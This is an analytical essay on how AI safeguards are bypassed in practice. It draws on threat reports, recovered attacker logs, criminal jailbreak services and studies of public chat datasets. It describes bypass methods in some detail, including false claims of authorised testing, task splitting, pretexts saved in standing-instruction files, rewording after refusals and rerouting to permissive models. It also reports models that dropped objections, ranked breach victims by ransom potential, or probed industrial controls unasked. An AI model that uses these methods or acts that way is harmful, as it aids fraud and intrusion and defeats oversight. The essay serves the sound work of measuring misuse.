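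The Chinese police case is the clearest failure of the three. The user asked Claude to produce a weekly report for "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude correctly refused at first, but that further prompting produced advice on which citizens to intercept, summon for questioning or monitor closely. Anthropic doesn't say whether the user changed the request or just repeated it, or how many tries it took.

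A warning from Claude can be even easier to get past than a refusal. A user working for Russian state media produced claims that Claude marked as unverified, then told Claude to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. I left this case out of the table because Claude hadn't refused anything.

### Splitting up the work

The Iranian malware developer is the only user in the table for whom Anthropic gives a refusal rate. Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller sessions. The results included a fake antivirus login page that stole passwords and a program that recorded what people typed into a messaging app.

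We don't know how much of this came from splitting requests up, because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller requests, and one in ten of the direct requests got through anyway. Still, the contrast fits what we would expect, since a fake login page has the same parts as a real one, and Claude had far less reason to refuse any single part.

The weapons developers in Yemen were working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. As with GTG-1002, this could just be a sensible way to organise the work. But these users also hid their goals and the products the software was meant for, and Anthropic concluded that they spread the work over many sessions so that no single session would reveal their purpose.

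The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but it still test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, because the users returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that it could run offline.

### Moving to another model

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants presented the project as civilian research but planned to carry it out at a military institute.

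Investigators traced a request to an online platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developers knew that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator was back within days. The developers later changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and they wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for these changes because the developers described the problem as excessive refusals.

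Building such a platform takes some skill, but using one, like copying a public prompt, takes none. A virologist could type a request and get an answer without knowing that Claude would have refused. The platform also leaves Anthropic with misleading evidence, because a test designed to keep forbidden requests away from Claude makes Claude's record look better.

Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange about the application, as intended. But the research went ahead, and Claude later helped edit the written results. By then the researchers were describing their changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function, which sounds less alarming than a gain of function.

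The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The project aimed to study how the virus adapts to mammals, and the plan included introducing mutations linked to airborne spread. All of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic concludes that the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use these. That is plausible, but the company doesn't describe any specific request to a stronger model that was blocked. The researcher might have picked the weaker models because they were cheaper.

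The choice limited the help the researcher could get. Anthropic judged that Claude had provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less than a stronger model could have given. Switching to a weaker model therefore makes the help worse, which rewording a request may not do. The virology platform's customers may have avoided this problem, depending on how good the competitor's model was, which Anthropic doesn't discuss.

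### Harmful work that met no refusal

For the other 28 cases, Anthropic doesn't describe a refusal or a block. In one of them, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play the people on more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 real people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled.

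Claude couldn't recognize the fraud from a conversation alone, because many companies openly offer AI companions. In a few cases, Claude did identify the harm in its reasoning, including when customers revealed a serious illness or acute distress, but it carried on. Classifying this one operation as a jailbreak would add 2.36 million messages to a count of jailbroken messages.

Other users also made requests that would have been fine from somebody else. A Kenyan operation had Claude write batches of 50 political posts that looked spontaneous, and used the same template to advertise shops. A buyer for the Russian defence industry asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic says such cases are especially hard to catch because each request seems ordinary.

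Some users barely disguised what they were doing. In two Chinese surveillance operations, users told Claude to act as an analyst working for the Chinese state. This was role-play, but the role described the real purpose of the work quite accurately. Anthropic found that in one of its Chinese police cases, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard stopping it.

In biology, Anthropic had decided to allow some of the work. It designed its classifiers to keep novices from making known biological weapons, so they mostly let through research on new toxins that might also become painkillers. They also let a user draft an entire grant application on poxviruses with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. The proposed experiments would have weakened the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably tell these purposes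 apart, and that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

The report's main chapter on hacking covers a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, students in China who searched for unknown software flaws, and criminals who stole data from thousands of companies' customers. Anthropic explains in detail how these users broke into systems with Claude, but doesn't mention any refusals or explain how they got Claude to help. Claude may have complied from the start, or the users may have told it they were security testers, as GTG-1002 did. Anthropic may also have withheld a method that still works. These cases are among the most serious in the report, but they can't be counted as evidence for either simple or sophisticated jailbreaks.

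### Stolen keys, resellers and VPNs

Many of the same users tried to hide their location or whose account they were using. This hinders monitoring and gets them past the company's regional restrictions.

The simplest tool is a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to register for Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in Iran. They then repeatedly told Claude where they were, what they did and which institutions they worked for. They evidently expected Anthropic to check their location but not to find out what they told the model.

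Other users spread their work over many accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, and the Iranian malware developer used free accounts under 16 organisations. In the 832-account study, Guru and colleagues treat each account as one actor, so a person with 29 accounts in a sample that size would count as 29 actors, or 3.5% of the total.

Resellers create the opposite problem, since one account can conceal many people. The user who drafted the poxvirus application was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers sharing a reseller's account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' login details. If that model refused a request, the buyer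 would have thought Claude had refused it.

Stolen API keys are also attractive because someone else pays for their use. Criminals connected with ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacktivist who ran his campaign on stolen keys wrote software to rotate between them so that his requests blended in with the owners'.

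A Russian-speaking criminal attacked the AI companies themselves. He hid malicious instructions in material that one company's automated testing system would process, and obtained the system's keys. He then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. He wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, but failed. This took far more skill than claiming a false job title, but he was trying to gain access to a model, not to get past its refusals.

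The virology platform's case shows that a classifier can work despite this kind of concealment. The platform sent requests through a service that keeps no record of their content, so Anthropic's investigators had little to read afterwards. The classifier still blocked the grant application because it checked the request as it arrived, regardless of who had sent it.

### No malicious hacking found on Fable or Mythos

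Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Every hacking case in the September 2026 report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company says the newer models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do this kind of harmful work.

In one case that directly supports this, a Chinese AI company trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities gave up and turned to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. Mishcon de Reya found in its own tests that Fable also blocked routine work by security professionals. The firm notes that Anthropic keeps Fable requests for 30 days to look for misuse, which would put off anyone who relies on a service that keeps no records.

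But few attackers had the chance to use these models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic planned to give Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 came out in June, so it was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and Anthropic withdrew it for part of that time. The 832-account study ended before Fable 5's release, so it has no data on that model.

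Finding no use of Fable in six operations, the number in the hacking chapter, would be unsurprising even if its special safeguards had made no difference. As a rough calculation, suppose that Fable was available for a third of the period and that, without those safeguards, attackers would have used it for a quarter of their operations in that time. Each operation would then have a one in twelve chance of involving Fable, and the chance that none of six independent operations did would be (11/12)⁶, or about 59%. A wider search of Fable's traffic that also found nothing would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't describe one.

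Fable passes flagged requests to another model, which also affects the count. An attacker who starts on Fable could get help from an Opus model, and Anthropic doesn't explain which model that case would count against. In biology, the fallback is currently Opus 5, according to Anthropic's help pages. Opus 5 drafted the poxvirus application, so a customer who had sent the same request to Fable might well have been passed to Opus 5.

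## Attacks reconstructed by outside investigators, and the criminal market for jailbreaks

AI coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save a log of each session on the computer where they run. Some hackers have exposed these logs by mistake, which can give investigators a nearly complete record of what the hackers asked for. In the cases investigators have reconstructed from these logs, the hackers usually bypassed the agent's safeguards by falsely claiming to have permission.

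These records help fill the gaps in threat reports, which cover only misuse that a developer has noticed and chosen to publish. Investigators who hold the attacker's own files can see which requests succeeded, including any that the developer missed. Other researchers can also check the investigators' work, which they couldn't do with Anthropic's account of the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic released no technical traces of the campaign, and that independent researchers disputed the account as a result.

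Logs are biased too, because they come from people who slipped up. Careful attackers are probably under-represented, and they may also be the people most able to build a sophisticated jailbreak. The cases below all involve hacking or fraud, so we can learn little from them about violent offenders, who may not need a bypass at all. For example, a chatbot would normally answer the Las Vegas bomber's questions about ammunition speeds and fireworks law.

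### The amateur who breached 14 companies

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, describes a man who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Code and, to a lesser extent, Codex. Ahmed's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (2026) brought the case to a wider audience in August. The man had copied the agents onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner found him there, downloaded his working folder and gave it to OALABS, a malware research group. The folder held more than 1,000 sessions, including his prompts, the models' reasoning and any policy violations the agents had recorded.

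Many of the prompts were vague. The attacker would name a target and tell Claude to "recon this", and Claude would look for exposed services, find possible flaws, write code to exploit them and collect the data. He presented his requests as part of an authorised red-team exercise, a test attack that an organisation commissions on itself.

Claude blocked him nine times and Codex once, or about one block for every hundred sessions. He responded by rewording the request more mildly and stressing that the exercise was authorised. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), this worked in most cases. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which a security tester doesn't need to know. He eventually got a list of options, including extortion and selling the data. In one session, Claude wrote a report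 titled "Goldmine" that ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

The models may have objected more often than the ten blocks show, because OALABS counted recorded policy violations and a model can also decline in an ordinary reply. The attacker attached the false story to his requests from the start, so it's unclear how much he needed it. A count from these logs would be about ten if it covered rephrasings, but might be in the hundreds if it covered pretexts.

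The blocks don't seem to have been well targeted either. OALABS ran into several policy violations while using Claude for a legitimate project, building a tool to read the attacker's logs. The attacker was using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old, and OALABS thinks this may have made the models more willing to help.

He hadn't paid for Claude. His copy came from a software developer's hacked server, and his folder held other stolen copies. He was careless about his identity, and once asked Claude to edit a CV that gave his full name. Attackers like him are the most likely to be found through exposed logs.

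### The theft of Mexican government data

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one unidentified person broke into at least nine Mexican government bodies and took about 195 million taxpayer records. The Israeli security startup Gambit Security found the attacker's conversations with Claude on the open internet. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) covers the first findings, and SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) summarises Gambit's full report.

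The attacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. When the instructions included deleting logs and command history, Claude objected that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions".

The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a long set of penetration-testing notes. Check Point explains that the notes went into Claude Code's file of standing instructions, so the attacker didn't have to repeat the jailbreak. About 40 minutes after the first refusal, the attacker was running code on a live government server. Over the whole campaign, Claude executed 5,317 commands in response to 1,088 prompts across 34 sessions.

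This attack took more preparation than the 14-company case. The attacker had set up the project and written prompts in November, weeks before the first break-in. But the bypass was simple. The attacker, who was fairly capable, gave a false reason and then pasted in a document.

Oasis Security, a second firm that read files from the attacker's server, came to a slightly different conclusion. *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) attributes the jailbreak to role-play and says Claude complied after the attacker had repeatedly changed the scenario. Anthropic also said the hacker kept probing until something worked, and that Claude refused some requests even after the campaign had started. It isn't clear whether the notes or the persistence mattered more.

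OpenAI said that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. The recovered files, however, show that the attacker wrote a program that sent data from 305 of the tax authority's servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 reports for planning the next steps. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI meant only the requests that its models recognised as harmful, since describing how a server is set up is normal work for an administrator. But anyone relying on OpenAI's statement alone would have recorded a failed attempt at misuse.

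Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems were affected, but SOCRadar lists stolen data from both. The case for an intrusion at Monterrey's water utility is stronger because a third firm, Dragos, examined it. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, draws on more than 350 recovered files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos found well-known hacking techniques carried out unusually fast. Without being asked to, Claude also identified a system that might lead to the utility's industrial controls. It tried many passwords on that system, but none worked.

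### A larger collection of exposed logs

A few detailed cases can't show what is typical. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of logs that many different attackers had left exposed, from products including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to be allowed to do the work and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks for getting past safeguards.

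Users often said they owned the equipment or were taking part in a hacking competition or bug bounty. Others split up risky work or saved a general statement of permission in the model's memory. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that some started a new session partway through a task.

This is the most direct outside evidence so far, and it points clearly to simple methods. However, Talos doesn't report how many attackers it studied, how many of their requests the models refused, or how often each method worked, so "most of the time" can't be turned into a percentage.

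Five of its cases show how differently a refusal can turn out.

| User | Claim or role given to the model | Objections | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person controlling nearly 2,000 Android TVs | Testing the defences of a home network | Repeated, once the real purpose became clear | The model had already built the basic tool for flooding a target with traffic |
| Bulk emailer | The addresses belonged to former users of the emailer's own site | The model called the plan close to phishing | The model withdrew its objection after this one unverified claim |
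| Spanish-speaking hacker | The model was a criminal hacker called Alex | Refused to look for flaws in a Telegram app | The hacker switched to an uncensored model, which went on to copy data on more than 1,300 users |
| Brazilian Portuguese-speaking security tester | The site or server was the tester's own | Refused to run one exploit without written permission, and declined to make a form for stealing passwords | In other sessions the model attacked logins, making about 1.9 million failed guesses in one of them |
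| Chinese-speaking hacker | A hacking competition | None described | The model found a way to watch recordings from live cameras without an account |

In the first case, the model objected repeatedly, but mostly after it had delivered what the user wanted, so a count of refusals would overstate how well it resisted. The objections still hindered the user, who couldn't program and had to argue with the model over each repair.

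The Brazilian case is ambiguous because Talos found signs of genuine consulting work, but also attacks on systems that the tester knew were outside the target. In another case, the user seems to have been an honest researcher with a list of the systems a client had authorised, and the model helped document more than 40 findings. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but the models have to support people who do this work for a living.

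Hephaestus, a toolkit that runs a whole break-in without human help, is the closest thing to a sophisticated bypass in the study. Building it took skill, but it still relies on task splitting. It divides the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and describes each job in neutral language, so that no agent has the full plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

Investigators found no evidence of a jailbreak in some attacks. Talos describes a French-speaking hacker who used AI to build a system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The system collected information from 54 of the 9,180 entries on its target list. Talos recovered the hacker's standing instructions and tools but no conversation, so we don't know whether the model refused anything. Check Point describes a similar operation, Bissa Scanner, with more than 900 confirmed break-ins. Its operator used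 Claude to understand and improve the scanning software, and investigators documented no jailbreak. As with the main hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, we can't count either case as involving a simple or a sophisticated jailbreak.

### Trim's tutorial and attack tool

The evidence about Trim, a Russian-speaking hacker, is weaker because it comes from his own forum posts. Maor (2026), who works for the security company Cato Networks, reports in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* that Trim joined a Russian-language crime forum in March 2026 and posted a guide to getting past the safeguards on Claude Opus. Maor dates the post to 13 March, but *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates it to 31 March.

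The guide listed six techniques, and Maor describes three. In one, the user builds a false professional identity through innocent questions before making the harmful request. In another, the user tells the model to consider only the structure of some code and ignore its purpose. In the third, the user restarts the chat with an excuse and a milder version of the refused request. A person can do all three by typing, although it may have taken Trim some time to work out which techniques were reliable.

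Trim claimed that the third technique works 90% of the time. Maor doesn't report any test of this, and Trim said he was posting to build a reputation. He also recommended several other models for cases where Claude kept refusing, and a way to run an uncensored model on a rented server for $3 an hour. These recommendations suggest that his jailbreaks didn't always work.

In June he returned with AI Pentest Checker, a tool that scans websites for weaknesses and, he said, produces a report in under ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 examines the most serious flaws, and a Chinese model, GLM-5, writes the reports. The product also uses 14 conventional scanning tools, so it isn't clear how much the jailbroken model adds. Trim offered free access to the first fifty testers and looked for business partners. He advertised it as a commercial attack tool, but Maor names no paying customers or victims, so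 Trim may not have sold many copies.

Trim also said that he adapted his instructions to Claude from a leaked system prompt (the hidden text a developer places before a conversation) for Fable 5. Maor considers this a significant escalation, since an attacker who knows the exact rules can look for ways around them. That seems overstated, because Trim's tool runs on Opus, and Fable's protections include training and separate classifiers, which a leaked prompt can't disable.

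### Xanthorox and other services

Trim's tool openly used Claude. The developer of Xanthorox, a chatbot advertised on criminal forums since February 2025, claimed to have built custom models that ran on private servers and didn't depend on any AI company. Access cost $300 a month, payable in cryptocurrency.

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested these claims for the security company Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They asked the chatbot for its hidden instructions, and it supplied them. The instructions were to disregard guidelines and moral limits. A developer who controlled the model, as this one supposedly did, should have had little need for them. The chatbot also identified itself as Google's Gemini Pro. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, but Google confirmed to the researchers that Xanthorox was accessing its models. In February 2026, Google reported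 that the service ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and that it had disabled the accounts involved.

The jailbreak worked at least for programming, as Xanthorox wrote clear, usable malicious code on request. It was much less helpful with other tasks because it couldn't search the internet and didn't know about fairly recent software flaws. Its terms also banned customers from making phishing sites. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the developer held back features because Google might have noticed what they were for. If so, Google's monitoring limited what the service could offer even though the model's refusals had failed.

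Much of Xanthorox's reputation may come from marketing. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* calls one of its promotional screen recordings an advertising stunt and criticises security blogs for adding to the mystique. Other sellers' claims call for the same caution. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* describes a forum user who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's system prompt one day after the model's release. It also reports offers of jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 on Telegram. Anyone can make such claims, so a count of forum posts would be a poor measure of how many working jailbreaks are for sale.

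Other services are designed similarly to Xanthorox. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a tool offered on the forum BreachForums that seems to be xAI's Grok with added instructions to ignore its safeguards. Google found that criminals struggle to develop their own models and depend on established ones. Sancho and colleagues think this is because models that criminals can run themselves still can't match the quality of the leading commercial services.

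The number of customers would be a better measure of use than the number of adverts. Neither Google nor Sancho and colleagues report how many people subscribed to Xanthorox, so its share of AI misuse could be large or negligible.

### One jailbreak, many customers

With some services, the customer doesn't have to talk to a chatbot. Check Point describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that helps its customers take over people's Microsoft accounts. Its software then reads up to 5,000 of a victim's emails, looks for upcoming payments, and drafts a fraudulent message in the victim's style. The software jailbreaks two of Meta's open-weight Llama models with prompts that customers never see, using the pretext that the models are security analysts carrying out an authorised test.

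The service also divides its work between models according to risk. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only to translate stolen emails, a task that looks innocent to a company monitoring its traffic. It writes the fraudulent messages with the Llama models, which Check Point believes are monitored less strictly.

EvilTokens processes emails in batches of 250, so a full set of 5,000 takes 20 requests. If 100 customers each put ten mailboxes of that size through the service, the model would receive 20,000 requests containing the same false job title. Counting requests would give 20,000 jailbreaks and counting offenders would give 100 customers, but only one person would have written a jailbreak.

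This makes it hard to classify cases as simple or sophisticated. Besides adding the hidden instructions, Xanthorox's developer seems to have trained the underlying model further to weaken its refusals. That training takes specialist knowledge, but a subscriber needs only $300 to use the result.

Buying a jailbreak also differs from copying a free prompt from the internet. The seller supplies the account, so the customer doesn't have to open one with the AI company. Xanthorox's $2,500-a-year package includes round-the-clock support, so customers can presumably ask the seller to fix the jailbreak when it stops working.

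The sellers' methods are often simple too. EvilTokens relies on a false job title, as did the man who breached 14 companies, and the Grok tool appears to rely on written instructions. The sellers' customers may be paying mostly for convenience and anonymity. Check Point found that less skilled users on criminal forums still debate whether to use commercial models, jailbreak services or models they run themselves. More advanced attackers use commercial models where they can, switch to uncensored ones when they meet restrictions, and split risky tasks into smaller requests.

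## What millions of ordinary chatbot conversations show

Researchers have published several large collections of conversations between chatbots and the general public. The users weren't selected for notable behavior, so the collections can show what people commonly do when a chatbot refuses a request. In the most direct count, users sent another message in the same chat after about one refusal in seven, and most of those messages repeated or reworded the request.

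Few of these users are likely to be serious criminals. Most of the conversations come from services that asked people to let researchers publish their chats, and someone planning a crime has good reason to use a different one. The logs are therefore better evidence of people's habits than of how common dangerous misuse is.

### Sorting conversations by toxicity

The study by Creo and Castro Fernandez covers 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. About 90% come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which researchers collected by letting the public use chatbots online. The rest include conversations people chose to share and material from two events at the hacking conference DEF CON, where participants tested models for weaknesses.

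Comparing jailbreaks with normal conversations required labeling all of them automatically. Software gave each side's messages a toxicity score, which is high for abuse, threats and sexual content. A conversation counted as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a successful one if the chatbot's side did too.

| Label | User's side toxic? | Chatbot's side toxic? | Conversations | Share |
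|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | Yes | Yes | 36,288 | 1.6% |
| Unsuccessful jailbreak | Yes | No | 73,941 | 3.3% |
| Normal | Any other combination | Any other combination | 2,114,400 | 95.0% |

By these labels, 5% of conversations were jailbreak attempts and a third of the attempts worked. Neither figure is a jailbreak rate, because the rule was applied "regardless of user intent" and doesn't test whether the model refused anything or whether the user tried to get past a refusal. Four invented conversations show how the rule can go wrong.

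| Conversation | Likely label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for an explicit story and a permissive model writes it | Successful jailbreak | The user bypassed nothing |
| A user swears at the chatbot over a wrong answer and gets a polite apology | Unsuccessful jailbreak | The user wanted nothing harmful |
| A user claims to be a security tester and gets code for breaking into a server | Normal | A pretext worked |
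| A user divides a malware project into polite programming questions | Normal | Task splitting worked |

Sexual requests probably make up much of the 5%. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced that dataset, reports that 88.5% of the user messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool were sexual. But the rule would probably label most of the hacking described in earlier sections as normal. For example, the man who breached 14 companies gave Claude short work instructions that contained nothing toxic.

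The total also depends on the toxicity detector. When Zhao and colleagues ran two detectors over the same WildChat messages, one flagged 8.1% and the other 6.1%. Only 3.7% of messages were flagged by both, and 10.5% by at least one. The team read some of the messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each detector was missing many toxic messages. With different software, Creo and Castro Fernandez's 5% could have been much higher or lower, even if every toxic conversation had been a jailbreak.

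### Are jailbreaks more complicated than normal messages?

Creo and Castro Fernandez used 103,981 of the conversations for their main analysis. They tried to take the same number from each dataset and each label, up to 10,000 at a time, which gave the small DEF CON datasets much more weight than they had in the full collection. They measured complexity in 12 ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how much the text could be compressed, and how well a small language model could predict it.

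To compare two groups of messages, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

*X* and *Y* are the scores of random messages from the first and second groups, respectively. Delta is 1 if every message in the first group scores higher than every message in the second, −1 if every message scores lower, and 0 if neither group tends to score higher.

The 12 measures and three possible pairs of labels gave 36 comparisons, with an average delta of 0.016. Ignoring ties, this means a message from the first group would score higher than one from the second 50.8% of the time, barely above chance.

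Only three comparisons exceeded 0.15 in size, the paper's threshold for a non-negligible difference. All three compared successful jailbreaks with normal conversations, on length (0.20), variety of vocabulary (−0.18) and compression (−0.16). The length figure means a message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. These three differences may be the same one, because longer texts tend to repeat more of their words.

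People whose messages the software flagged wrote much like everyone else. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the delta was smaller than 0.15 in either direction. This is more informative than the average of 0.016, because deltas of 0.20 and −0.20 would cancel out in an average.

However, the study measures how complicated the messages were, which is a weak guide to how sophisticated the bypass was. Automated task splitting, for example, is a sophisticated method that may send the target model only short, ordinary questions. Someone who pastes in a long public jailbreak prompt sends a complicated message, but doing so takes little skill.

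### Is there a ceiling on human jailbreaks?

Creo and Castro Fernandez conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity close to normal conversation, perhaps because of the limits of human language and thought. They see this as a reason to doubt that attackers and defenders are in an endless arms race. As further evidence, they report that WildChat users' messages didn't become more complex over time, while the chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023. They attribute the drop in toxicity to a model update.

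Their comparison could have missed a fairly large minority of sophisticated attackers. If 10% of jailbreak messages were more complex than every normal message and the other 90% were just like normal ones, delta would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10, which the authors would call negligible. The result therefore fits the view that most jailbreaks are simple, but it would look the same if one in ten were very elaborate.

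The paper also examines the most extreme messages. None of its measures followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are relatively common, and the paper interprets this as a sign of natural limits. But the two alternatives it tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no maximum either. Under those distributions, very complex jailbreaks would be rarer but still possible.

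The study's WildChat data is also old, running from April 2023 to the end of April 2024, when users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a chat window. If a simple prompt usually worked, people had little reason to try anything harder, so the apparent ceiling on complexity could reflect weak safeguards as much as limited ingenuity. The best evidence against this explanation is that messages stayed about as complex after the June 2023 update as before it. But the data covers less than a year after that update, and the study doesn't examine how people respond to the much stronger safeguards of 2026.

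Creo and Castro Fernandez accept that researchers might exceed the ceiling with a more complex jailbreak that the public could then copy. The history of shared prompts suggests that copying such a jailbreak would be easier than creating it.

### Who writes public jailbreak prompts, and who pastes them

Many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations, were exact copies of texts circulating online. Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent ones. At most 1,297 users, or 0.6% of the total, sent them, if each internet address represents one user. The most popular prompt was used 3,903 times by only 211 users, or about 18 times each on average. Copying was therefore concentrated among a small group of persistent users, although counting all public prompts would give a higher total.

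The seven prompts had success rates between 16% and 71%. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as a success if a toxicity detector flagged it, which favours prompts that people use for sexual stories. A prompt that produced working malware in polite language would have counted as a failure.

The people who wrote such prompts were mostly amateurs too. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreak prompts, from at least 803 accounts. Nearly four in five of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once.

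A few people put in much more work. Twenty-eight accounts kept producing jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. If none of those prompts overlapped, these accounts, 3.5% of the total, supplied about 18% of the collection. The most prolific account shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and adapted them as new models came out.

Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreak prompts into 131 "communities", or families of similarly worded prompts. The oldest large family told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules called DAN, short for "do anything now". Later families used more tricks and longer prompts. The average jailbreak prompt had 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about one and a half times as many as an ordinary shared prompt, and the average grew during 2023. This seems to conflict with Creo and Castro Fernandez's finding that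 complexity was stable, but the two studies looked at different people. The few who write prompts for others may have put more work into them while the average user's prompts stayed much the same.

Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly. A collection of public prompts will therefore miss some that their authors most wanted to protect.

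### How shared prompts stopped working

Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the prompts, five from each of the 11 largest families, on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred its models from answering. They repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question asked plainly | With an average jailbreak prompt | With the best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
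| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

By November, the model answered plain questions more often, on average, than questions with a well-known jailbreak prompt. The figures for plain questions are high partly because the test included legal advice, financial advice and political lobbying, which the model usually helped with anyway. Jailbreak prompts had made the most difference on topics where the model was most cautious. For questions about illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of plain requests and 52% of those with a jailbreak prompt.

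OpenAI hadn't announced what it changed. Shen and colleagues found that the November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with a jailbreak prompt that had stopped working. It seems to have reacted to the prompt's wording rather than to a harmful request. When the researchers used software to reword the prompts or add typing errors, the average success rate recovered to between 27% and 39%. The update therefore stopped people who pasted known prompts, but worked less well against people who changed them slightly.

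More recent results suggest that copied prompts now work much less often. *PrompTrend* (2025) collected jailbreaks from online communities and reports success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. 42.9% of the jailbreaks first appeared on Discord. The success rates aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones because the models and tests were different. A 2.8% success rate would still be useful to someone willing to try dozens of prompts, provided that the prompts didn't all fail for the same reason.

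### Thousands of tactics in ordinary chats

A jailbreak prompt often combines several tactics, such as a fictional setting, a character without rules and a disclaimer. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) catalogued these tactics in real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers identified 35 tactics in about 200 prompts they read themselves, then had GPT-4 look for those and new ones in 16,854 prompts. GPT-4 found 105,438 examples, about six per prompt, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters. Role play, fictional characters and coded language were among the most common themes.

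Ordinary users could still be relying on simple methods despite the thousands of tactics. Most of the themes are things that anyone can type, and several can describe a single idea. For example, telling the chatbot to play a villain who ignores ethics could count as role play, a fictional character and a denial of ethical limits. GPT-4 also found almost two tactics per prompt in a sample from an older set of safety-training data, which the researchers considered not very adversarial, so some of the six tactics are probably a product of asking a model to look for them.

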